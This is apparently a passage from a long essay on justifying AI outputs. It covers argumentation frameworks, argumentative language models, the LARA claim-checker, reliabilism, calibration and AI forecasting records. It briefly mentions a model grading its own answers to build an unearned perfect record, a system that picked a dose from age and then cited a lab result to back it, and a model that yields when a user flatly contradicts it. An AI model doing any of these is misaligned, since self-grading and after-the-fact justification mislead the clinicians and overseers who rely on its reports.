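They also argue that circular support is inevitable if a system treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable, accepts the result of any kind of tool as an observation, and lets statements from a model affect how firmly it asserts a claim. For example, if a tool passes the agent's claim to a second model and that model agrees, the system records the agreement as an observation and asserts the claim more firmly, though it has gained no new information about the world.

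The conclusion follows almost directly from the second assumption, that the system treats a model's opinions as observations. Without that assumption it doesn't follow, and Romanchuk and Bondar state that labelling generators and excluding their results prevents the problem. Ren's EG-VAR already works this way, because only tools that run fixed queries can produce the tokens that a "Verified" claim needs. Circular support therefore results from a common design that engineers can avoid.

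"Circular" is also too strong for some cases. If the second model analyzed a scan that the first was not given, its opinion is new evidence, much like a second doctor's. The hospital might reasonably give that opinion some weight if the model has usually been right about such scans, but it would be a mistake to record it as a measurement.

Labelling the tools doesn't solve the whole problem either. Suppose a model misread a letter last month and entered an eGFR of 38 in the patient's file. A database query today is an observer and correctly returns what is in the file, but the number is still a model's mistake. The label therefore has to stay with each value, as it can in a provenance record. Web searches have the same problem, since a search can confirm that a page contains a sentence, but a language model may have written the page.

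## Argumentation frameworks: a claim must survive objections

Citations and provenance records cover only the support for a claim. They don't show that a colleague questioned the blood test an hour ago, or what the doctor replied. Argumentation theorists accept a claim only if it survives objections, so they want a justification object to list those objections and the answers to them.

### Arguments and attacks

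In the standard theory, from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), a dispute consists only of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. The content of the arguments makes no difference. Dung wanted to capture the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

Suppose a colleague objects to the 50 mg dose and the doctor replies:

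- A: The patient should get 50 mg, because the lab measured an eGFR of 38 and the label gives that dose.
- B: The lab result is out of date. The file gives a date in March, so it doesn't show how well the kidneys work now.
- C: March is when the doctor ordered the test. The lab took the blood on Tuesday.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Dung uses this idea to define several kinds of set:

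- Conflict-free: no member attacks a member. {A, C} qualifies, and {A, B} doesn't.
- Admissible: conflict-free, and the set defends all its members. {A} fails because it has no answer to B, but {A, C} passes.
- Preferred: admissible, and no larger admissible set contains it.
- Stable: conflict-free, and the set attacks every argument outside it.
- Grounded: the set that results from starting with nothing and repeatedly adding whatever the current set defends.

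The grounded set for the dose takes three steps to compute:

1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers. C is the only one, so the set becomes {C}.
2. C attacks B, which is A's only attacker. So {C} defends A, and the set becomes {A, C}.
3. {A, C} defends nothing new, so the procedure stops.

The dose of 50 mg therefore stands. A and C are "in", and B is "out" because a member of the grounded set attacks it. In this case {A, C} is also the only preferred set and the only stable one.

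Before the doctor replied, the framework contained only A and B. Nothing attacked B, so the grounded set was {B} and the dose was not accepted. The objection defeats the recommendation and the reply restores it, without anyone having to delete or rewrite A. In justification logic, someone had to remove a discredited result by hand.

Sometimes neither of two conflicting arguments wins. Take again the two tests of one sample that gave eGFRs of 38 and 53. Argument M is that the dose is 50 mg, based on one test, and argument N is that it is 100 mg, based on the other. Each attacks the other. The empty set defends neither, so the grounded set stays empty and both arguments are undecided. There are two preferred sets, {M} and {N}, one for each way of resolving the conflict. Dung's own example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican, but presumably a pacifist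 because he was a Quaker.

"Undecided" is a useful answer for a pharmacist, who then knows to order another test. The conflict also doesn't spread to unrelated claims, as it would in the basic justification logic J. If someone finds that the analyser failed its control sample before the second test, that discovery is a new argument against N. It defends M, so 50 mg is "in" again.

### Building arguments from rules

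Dung's theory takes the arguments and attacks as given, while structured systems such as ASPIC+ build them from rules. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in a closely related system called ASPIC−. A strict rule has no exceptions. For example, if the eGFR is 38, it is between 30 and 45. A defeasible rule normally holds but can have exceptions. For example, if the eGFR is between 30 and 45, the dose is normally 50 mg. An argument is a chain of such rules that starts from facts or assumptions.

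Once an argument has parts, an objector can attack it in three places:

- Rebutting targets the conclusion. "The kidney specialist recommends 100 mg, so the dose should be 100 mg."
- Undercutting targets a defeasible step. "This patient has had a serious allergic reaction to sitagliptin, so the dosing rule doesn't apply."
- Undermining targets a premise. "The lab swapped two samples, so this patient's eGFR isn't 38."

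The colleague's objection about the date (B) undercuts the step from the measurement to the conclusion, though it is easy to misclassify. The colleague accepts that the lab once measured 38, but denies that an old measurement shows how the kidneys work today. The doctor's reply undermines the objection by disputing its premise that the blood dates from March. If the kind of attack is recorded, the doctor can see what sort of answer would help. For example, more evidence that the lab measured 38 correctly would not answer B.

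These systems can also rank rules and assumptions by strength. In ASPIC−, an argument is as strong as its weakest link. An undercut succeeds whatever its rank, but a rebuttal fails if it is weaker than the part it attacks. A hospital that ranks repeat tests above first tests would settle the dispute between M and N.

Researchers disagree about details that affect which claims survive objections. In ASPIC+, an objector cannot rebut a conclusion that comes directly from a strict rule and has to attack an earlier part of the argument instead. ASPIC− allows the rebuttal, and Bowers and colleagues point to an experiment in which allowing it was closer to how people judge arguments.

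Their program, ABDA-NL, gives such a system an ordinary-language interface. One of its built-in cases is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit between two men over a baseball. It has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which the program builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another argument undercuts this step on the grounds that his testimony was inconsistent. The program rejects the claim that Popov had possession but accepts that each man has a legitimate claim to the ball.

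Users can suspend an assumption and see which conclusions would change, or open a conclusion and follow the objections and replies down to the facts. They can also describe a new rule in plain English. A language model translates it into a formal rule, and the user has to confirm the translation before it takes effect. A conventional program then works out which arguments win and what follows. The language model plays no part in that step, so its mistakes are limited to translations that a user has approved and to its answers in a separate chat panel.

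Stipe Pandžić also adds attacks to the justification terms described earlier, in work summarised in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021). Each of his defeasible rules has a warrant, a justified conditional that licenses the step from the reason to the conclusion. If x is the lab record and u is the reason for the warrant "an eGFR of 38 means 50 mg", the argument for the dose is the term u·x. An undercutting argument gives a reason against the warrant, and a rebutting argument is a separate term for an incompatible conclusion. The pharmacist can still see from the term which reasons the argument uses, and new information can now defeat the argument.

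### Language models that argue both sides

Somebody has to write the arguments. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, give this job to a language model. Their system decides whether a claim is true in three stages:

1. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then writes an argument for and against each of those.
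2. The model gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1 for how convincing it is by itself.
3. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim. Above 0.5, the verdict is "true".

This differs from Dung's framework in that arguments can support each other as well as attack, and acceptance comes in degrees. DF-QuAD first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of all the supporters into one number:

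s = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It combines the attackers into a number a in the same way. If there are no supporters or no attackers, the corresponding number is 0. With b as the claim's own base score, the claim's strength is

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a,
- b − b(a − s) if a is greater than s.

For example, the claim that this patient should get 50 mg starts with a neutral base score of 0.5. The model scores the supporting argument from the lab result and the label at 0.8, and the objection that the result is out of date at 0.6. The support exceeds the objection by 0.2, so the claim's strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the verdict is "true". A doctor who thinks the supporting argument deserves only 0.3 can change its score. The objection then exceeds the support by 0.3, so the strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 and the verdict becomes "false".

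The doctor could instead leave the scores unchanged and add the reply about the date as an attack on the objection. If the reply has strength 1, the objection's strength falls from 0.6 to 0, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

Freedman and colleagues call this property contestability, and they prove two guarantees. Raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument on the opposing side never increases it. Someone who argues with a chatbot has no such guarantee. In one of their examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim, and a user who spotted a fallacy in the opposing argument could correct the verdict by lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5. A mistaken user could overturn a correct verdict in the same way.

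They tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim contains claims that take several steps of reasoning to judge, and MedClaim is drawn from medical board exams. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the version with one argument on each side. The last row averages over seven models on all three sets, plus GPT-4o on MedClaim.

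| Model and claims | Model's confidence alone | Chain of thought | Arguments, model scores the claim too | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 79 | 79 | 81 | 74 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 74 | 75 | 74 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 71 | 72 | 71 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 82 | 85 | 83 | 74 |
| Average of all 22 tests | 66 | 69 | 67 | 61 |

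The fourth column supports Freedman and colleagues' conclusion that their method performs comparably with chain of thought. But in that column, the claim's base score is the model's own unexplained confidence that the claim is true. Adding the arguments improves accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. When the base score is instead set to 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the verdict, accuracy drops by about six points. This suggests that the method's accuracy depended more on the model's unexplained confidence than on the arguments. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well write and score arguments better.

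The scores are the weakest part of the design, because the model that wrote the arguments also scores them. Romanchuk and Bondar would class such scores as opinions that a system must not record as observations. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares asking the model for a score with three methods that generate several texts and measure how well they agree. Asking was the most accurate in 25 of 36 settings and never significantly worse than the best method. The experiments used small models, with one run per setting. Asking could also beat these three methods and still produce poor scores.

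Training the scoring model helps more. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model so that the formula would produce the right verdicts. They also added an "uncertain" verdict for strengths between a third and two thirds. On 750 claims split evenly between true, false and uncertain, accuracy was 58.5% with the untrained model's scores and 67.7% with the trained scorer's. The same underlying model reached 63.5% when it answered directly and 65.9% when it was trained to answer directly. On a second set, of real-world claims, the trained scorer's verdicts were again more accurate than those from the untrained scores, but slightly less accurate than the best direct answers.

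As a side effect, this training made the scores follow argument quality less closely. The researchers had GPT-5 write arguments in descending order of quality and checked whether the scores followed that order. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the untrained model but only 0.71 for the most accurate scorer. When they also trained the scorer to follow the order, the correlation rose to 0.92, but accuracy fell back to 58.4%. A user who contests a score takes it as a measure of how good the argument is, and the scores that give the best verdicts may be worse at measuring that.

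DF-QuAD also counts repeated arguments as new ones. Suppose the model generates the objection about the date twice in different words and scores each version 0.6. The combined attack is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, which exceeds the support of 0.8, so the claim's score drops from 0.6 to 0.48 and the verdict changes from "true" to "false". The formula treats attackers as independent, the same mistake that inflated probabilities in provenance records.

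Merging similar arguments reduces this problem. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) combines arguments from several language models to predict events. Its program merges arguments that resemble each other and play the same role, and the better-performing version averages their scores. *MArgE* (2025) also draws arguments from several models, so that the verdict on a claim doesn't depend on one model's knowledge.

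Gorur and colleagues tested their method on 388 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 2,923 from Good Judgment Open. Some models received summaries of news articles from before each question closed. On Metaculus, this raised the accuracy of one version of Gemma 2 from 68% to 81%. On Good Judgment Open the effect was erratic, and *New York Times* summaries cut the accuracy of one version of Llama 3 from 75% to 44%. Two models combined often did better than at least one of them alone, and sometimes better than both. A second layer of arguments frequently made the forecasts worse, probably because many of those arguments were irrelevant.

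### LARA: four statuses for a research claim

The verdicts of argumentative language models don't distinguish between a claim that nobody has argued for properly and one whose arguments have failed. He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, make this distinction for research papers. In their language, LARA, a person or an AI agent writes down a paper's claims, evidence, arguments and known objections as a program. A checker confirms that every argument is complete and every attack is of a permitted kind. It then computes the grounded set and gives each claim a status:

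- Justified: at least one complete argument for the claim is in.
- Contested: no argument for it is in, but at least one is undecided.
- Defeated: it has complete arguments, and all of them are out.
- Gap: it has no complete argument.

Whether an argument is complete depends on a policy that lists critical questions for each type of inference. In He and Liu's example, the questions for a controlled experiment are whether the assignment was random, the sample was large enough, and the effect holds on other data. An author who can't answer a mandatory question can't use that type of argument.

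In the example, a paper reports that a new method scores 0.74 on a test where the old one scores 0.71. It claims that 0.71 is less than 0.74 and that the new method improves accuracy. At first the authors have no evidence about other data, so the second claim is a gap. They then add that evidence and a complete argument, but their log also records a failed experiment in which the effect vanished when the data changed. The policy lists such a change as an exception, so the log entry undercuts the argument and the second claim is defeated.

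The defeat means that this argument no longer supports the claim, but the new method may still be better. The comparison of the two numbers stays justified throughout, because a small certified program has checked it and nobody can rebut or undercut a strict step. In the hospital, "38 lies between 30 and 45" would likewise stay justified after an allergy had defeated "the dose is 50 mg".

He and Liu also work through a peer review they constructed from a real paper's claims. At submission, two claims are justified and a third is a gap, because the paper doesn't report how much its results vary. The reviewers' objections then defeat both justified claims. The paper's authors fill the gap by supplying the missing figures. They also answer the objections to one defeated claim, which becomes justified again, but they have no answer for the other, so it stays defeated. Anyone can rerun the three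 rounds and see which argument caused each change.

Attacks also depend on whether two claims are about the same thing. For example, one paper may find that a method beats its rival while another finds that it doesn't. If both tested the same setting, the arguments attack each other and both claims are contested. Otherwise, there is no attack, and both claims can be justified.

Withdrawing evidence also removes any objections that depend on it. If a hospital sets aside a suspicious lab report, for example, another claim could become justified merely because an objection based on that report disappears. LARA marks such claims "evidence-blocked" instead. He and Liu prove that any claim the checker publishes as "justified" after a removal would also be justified with the removed material put back.

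That theorem is part of about 117,000 lines of Lean. The central result is that the statuses computed from the graph always match the statuses defined directly from the author's arguments and attacks. Three mathematical arguments are still on paper rather than in Lean, including part of the proof that LARA never justifies contradictory claims. The working checker is a separate Haskell program. It agreed with the Lean version on all 673 test inputs with a verdict and on 66 malformed ones, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the two always agree.

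The proofs cover what follows from a LARA program, and the author is responsible for what goes into it. The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches the English claim, whether the measurements are accurate, or whether the policy includes the right questions. The formalisation gap is therefore as wide as it is for Lean proofs.

### Objections nobody raised

An argument with no attackers is always in the grounded set. If nobody notices the date in the file, the 50 mg dose gets the same "justified" label as a dose that a dozen specialists have tried and failed to fault, and a reader who sees only the label can't tell the two cases apart.

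Data from He and Liu suggest that missing objections are common. They encoded 60 claims from 27 research records, some based on papers and some generated by AI agents. The checker classified 48 claims as gaps, nine as justified, three as defeated and none as contested. The whole sample contained only three valid attacks. The records also described many failed attempts, but only one of the 194 that the researchers classified served as an attack that defeated a claim. An AI model did the encoding in a single pass, so it may have left some objections in the records out of the programs.

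Critical questions are a partial remedy, since they require the author to address standard objections that no reviewer has raised. In the sample, 71 of 176 mandatory questions went unmet. LARA also rejects a program that contains two conflicting arguments without recording the attack between them, so an author can't include both and hide the conflict. But the questions cover only objections the policy's authors foresaw, and the conflict check covers only arguments already in the file.

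Argumentative language models always produce an objection because they are instructed to, but that guarantees little if the model lacks the relevant fact. A model that hasn't seen the date in the file will object to something else, and the record will then contain an answered objection while the real problem remains. Using several models, or giving one of them access to the file, makes this less likely.

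Objections can also be too easy to make. In Dung's framework, the objection "this patient was born under Virgo" defeats the dose as completely as the objection about the date, until someone replies. An opponent with a language model could produce thousands of these. LARA accepts only the kinds of attack its policy permits, ASPIC− lets a strong argument withstand a weak rebuttal, and DF-QuAD gives an objection little weight if its score is low. In each case, a person or model has to decide in advance which objections deserve attention, and can shut out a good one.

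### Which set of arguments counts

The same arguments and attacks can produce different verdicts under different rules for acceptance, which argumentation theorists call semantics. Suppose two records give eGFRs of 38 and 41 for the same sample. The arguments based on these records attack each other because the values contradict, but both support a 50 mg dose. Grounded semantics leaves both arguments undecided, so the dose is contested. Preferred semantics gives two acceptable sets, each containing an argument for 50 mg, so the dose is justified if a claim needs support in every preferred set.

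Either answer is defensible. The dose is the same whichever record is right, and delaying treatment has drawbacks. But two conflicting figures for one sample are also a reason to suspect the lab, in which case they may both be wrong.

He and Liu define their statuses for five semantics and prove that only "gap" never depends on the choice. If three arguments attack each other in a ring, stable semantics gives no answer because no stable set exists, whereas grounded semantics leaves all three undecided. He and Liu use grounded semantics because it always gives exactly one set, is cautious, and is quick to compute. Some alternatives are much harder to compute. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether a claim belongs to at least one complete set (an admissible set that contains everything it defends), even for the graphs that LARA programs can produce, which means that no known method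 solves the problem quickly in every case.

The numerical formulas are not settled either. Freedman and colleagues also tried a formula called quadratic energy, under which a change to an argument's score always changes the claim's strength. DF-QuAD lacks this property, so two overconfident scores can remove the effect of all the other arguments. If one supporter and one attacker both have strength 1, then s and a are both 1 and the claim keeps its base score, whatever the other arguments' scores are. Researchers are still proposing replacements, such as the one in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026).

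A hospital would have to fix its semantics before a dispute begins, because anyone who could choose it afterwards could sometimes choose the dose.

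## The case for trusting a track record without stated reasons

Defenders of track records doubt that people always need to write down reasons for others to check, as they do with proofs, provenance records, citations and argument graphs. A nurse relies on a thermometer because thermometers of that make have given correct readings, and nobody expects an argument for each reading. On this view, if the doses an AI system recommends have turned out right 94% of the time, that record is a good ground for accepting the next one.

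### Reliabilism

The view has a philosophical basis in reliabilism. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it was caused by a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception, memory and good reasoning justify beliefs because they mostly lead to truth, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't because they often lead to error. The process needn't be perfect, so a justified belief can be false.

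Goldman tests reasoning slightly differently, because even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if its premises are false. He requires that it produce mostly true conclusions from true premises, and that the premises themselves be justified.

Goldman leaves open whether a person with a justified belief can state the justification. Someone who had compelling evidence for a belief years ago may have forgotten it and be unable to give reasons now, but Goldman still counts the belief as justified.

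The AI system halved the dose because the patient was 84, and then found the kidney result to cite. If we treat its answer as a belief, under reliabilism it is only as justified as guessing doses from age is reliable. But the pharmacist who checked the written justification does have a justified belief, because comparing a dose with the lab record and the label is a reliable process. A reliabilist can therefore value checking as one reliable process among others.

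Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the theory to computer simulations. A simulation may run through far more steps than anyone could inspect, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. If people had to survey every step before believing a result, they could hardly ever believe one. Durán and Formanek argue that they may believe it if the simulation is reliable, and list four kinds of evidence for that:

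- Verification and validation: tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness: differently built models give the same result, as when researchers compared two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy.
- A history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

Their one disagreement with Goldman is that they think a researcher who calls a verification method reliable owes reasons for saying so, even though nobody has to justify each result step by step. They concede that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends, so the regress of reasons returns for claims about the method's reliability.

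Laurence BonJour's story of Norman shows why someone might want reasons even from a reliable source. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Through this power, he comes to believe that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism counts this belief as justified, but BonJour thinks it plainly isn't. Users of an untested AI system are in a similar position, even if all its answers are right.

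The test must also be able to reveal errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such successes, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. If a company lets a model grade its own answers, the model could build up a perfect record in the same way.

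### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. If doctors may rely on these drugs because trials show that they work, London argues, they may rely on an AI system that has proved accurate in tests. If they insist on a system they can explain, they could end up choosing a less accurate one, which would harm patients. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues that physicians should avoid such systems, treats this as the best objection to its position.

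Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false.

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on this dispute and found no consensus and no trend towards one. Some critics reply to London that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors went into the decision, and can withhold the drug if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can also compare a patient with the people in an AI system's training data. This requires the developer to publish who those people were, but not to explain any particular output.

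London's argument works well against a demand for mechanisms. It is weaker against a demand for justification objects, because these needn't contain any mechanism. The record for the 50 mg dose of sitagliptin, for example, doesn't explain why patients with weak kidneys need less of the drug. A doctor who prescribes lithium can likewise point to the diagnosis and the trials without explaining how the drug works, and a colleague can check both. Even a track record can serve as a leaf, if it states that the system was right in 940 of 1,000 test cases and that this case is like those. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the case is like the test cases.

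### Calibration and the Brier score

A single success rate applies equally to every answer. A system that states a probability for each claim could help users see which claims to doubt, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for the same 200 events, of which 140 happen. The first says 70% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the events happen, but the forecasts don't distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. The second says 90% for 150 of the events, of which 135 happen, and 10% for the other 50, of which 5 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful. If each event were a dose being correct, a pharmacist who checked only the 50 doses given a 10% chance would find 45 of the 60 errors.

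The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates the two. It counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and averages the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For the first forecaster, each event that happens adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each one that doesn't adds 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The second forecaster scores 0.09.

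The difference has a name. If we group the forecasts by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency in each group. It is 0 for both forecasters.
- Uncertainty depends only on the events. If a share f of them happens, it is f(1 − f), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 here.
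- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. It is 0 for the first forecaster, who has only one group, and 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12 for the second.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p. Someone who thinks 70% but says 90% to sound decisive expects a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21, the same as if they had said 50%.

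### Forecasting

Forecasting provides the best evidence for trusting a track record. Nobody knows the answers when the questions open, so a model can't have memorised them, and people can later check its forecasts against what happened without reading its reasoning.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. In summer 2026 the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). This is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), because two equally good teams would usually end up further apart by chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points.

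| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

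*AI forecasting in 2026* gives GPT-4.5's Brier score in October 2025 as 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records (lower is better). By July 2026 the leading AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his earlier judgement that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he could also point to the public leaderboard of the summer Metaculus Cup, where AI systems stood first, fourth and fifth on 20 August.

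A good score doesn't show where the skill comes from, though. ForecastBench includes questions on which forecasters can see a prediction market's current price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore earn a very good record on these questions by copying the market, and that record would be a poor guide to how well it forecasts where no market exists.

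### How far to believe a model's own number

Most users don't have a forecasting record to consult, only a chatbot's stated confidence. In recent tests, the usefulness of that confidence varied a great deal between models.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the evidence was clean, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated 123 answers at 90 or more, with an average of 98.5. If those ratings had been accurate, about two of the answers would have been wrong, but 21 were. When the evidence was buried, the model rated only five answers below 90. Four of the five were wrong, so the low ratings were informative, but 22 other wrong answers were rated 90 or more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. It was close to calibrated on clean evidence and slightly overconfident on buried evidence.

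*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 questions to 15 models. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its confidence accordingly. The most accurate model didn't have the best score, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. *ConfidenceBench* calls the model with the lowest score the best calibrated, but the score also rewards resolution, which is how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

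A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it will keep its answer when someone objects. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, yet it was extremely prone to back down when the user flatly contradicted it. A nurse who asked such a model for a dose and replied "that's wrong" might get a different dose without giving any new evidence.

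According to Bayesian epistemology, evidence for a claim should raise its probability, evidence against it should lower it, and irrelevant material should leave it unchanged. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether models' stated confidence follows these rules. They asked questions first without evidence, then with several kinds of evidence. The "lucky" kind contained the right answer but reached it by guesswork or faulty reasoning. The table shows average confidence and accuracy for GPT-4o on science questions and GPT-3.5 on arithmetic problems.

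| Evidence supplied | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73% | 74% | 7.8% |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70% | 76.5% | 6.6% |
| Lucky | 90.2% | 88% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Correct evidence raised confidence, as it should. But irrelevant text lowered GPT-4o's confidence by about six points, and faulty working that ended in the right number raised GPT-3.5's confidence to near certainty.

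GPT-3.5's rise in average confidence from 74% to 93% on false evidence may not break Bayes' rule, though it looks like the worst failure in the table. The rule applies to confidence in one fixed claim, whereas Kim and colleagues averaged the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave. If GPT-3.5 switched to the false explanation's answer, its confidence in its original answer may well have dropped. A person who trusted the source would have made the same mistake. Both models are now old, and the experiment would be worth repeating on current ones.

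### Where a record runs out

A record of past cases supports a new claim only if the new case belongs to the same class as the old ones, and every case belongs to many classes. Goldman noticed this himself, and philosophers now call it the generality problem. In Wilson's results, the team of the ten best AI systems scored −0.26 against the professionals, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so the record of "AI forecasters" depends on which systems are counted. Similarly, a dosing system might be right in 94% of all cases but in only two out of five cases that share a patient's unusual combination of illnesses, and no past case would match a full description of that patient.

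Goldman replies that people judge reliability well enough without settling the class. Someone who watches a friend sink 80% of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it. Forecasters also build records from predictions about one-off events, such as whether a certain company will file to go public by March, because the record concerns the forecaster and not the type of event. Justification objects have the same problem, since anyone who accepts a lab result as a leaf relies on the analyser's record with similar samples. These replies are good for ordinary cases but give little help with a patient whose illnesses are unusual, when a doctor would most want a second opinion.

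A track record also may not apply when conditions change. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade. Track records can also become outdated. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so anyone judging them by their record has to decide which years to count.

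Defenders of track records would keep scoring the system and use it only in conditions where someone has tested it. Blackman and Veerapen add that an explanation doesn't rule out such failures, since a wrong answer can come with an explanation that seems rational. But scoring is slow to reveal a drop in accuracy. If a system's accuracy falls from 94% to 84%, it will make about eight errors in the next 50 doses instead of three, and a hospital might take that for bad luck. A pharmacist with the lab record and the label could catch the first of those errors if it shows up in a leaf or a step.

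Some claims can't be checked against an outcome. If a surgeon decides that a patient is too frail for an operation, nobody finds out how the operation would have gone. A defender can point to the system's record on similar questions that do have answers, such as how frail patients fared when surgeons did operate. But those patients were probably stronger, which is why the surgeons operated, and no outcome will show whether the system's skill carries over to patients who didn't have the operation. Stated reasons help somewhat because colleagues can dispute the test results and the frailty scale, though that won't settle the question.

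A bare record also leaves a critic with nothing specific to dispute. Reliabilists accept that new information can undermine a belief from a reliable process. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alice sees a vase that looks red, and then a friend tells her that it is white but lit by red light. Alice knows that her belief depends on the colour she saw, so she can tell that the remark matters. The doctor who had only "94%" had no such way to tell whether the lab's call about the swapped samples mattered.

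Correcting the data and running the system again works for the samples if the hospital knows which input to correct, but it doesn't help someone who thinks the system applied the wrong rule. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness requires explanations when AI systems help to allocate medical resources. A patient who loses a place on a treatment list because of a system that is right 94% of the time has no way to show that their case is among the 6% it gets wrong.

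### Reliabilists who also want reasons

Marchal and colleagues, who proposed the audit trail described at the start, are close to reliabilism. They hold that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intentions, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. So their first requirement for an AI agent is competence that others can test. They want agreed thresholds for each field before wide deployment, and tests of whether an agent stays accurate as facts change.

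They also want its claims to be falsifiable, meaning set out so that someone could prove them wrong. They argue that nobody can engineer failure away entirely, so people need a way to find the faulty step and improve it. An agent should be able to show, for example, how much weight it gave to conflicting pieces of evidence. They also expect accuracy scores to become less useful if AI systems come to know more than people do in some field, because nobody could mark the answers. Evaluators would then have to judge whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

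These demands are compatible with reliabilism. The process behind a claim may be what justifies it, but other people still need reasons in order to find out whether the process is reliable and to repair it when it isn't. Durán and Formanek ask for reasons at the same point.

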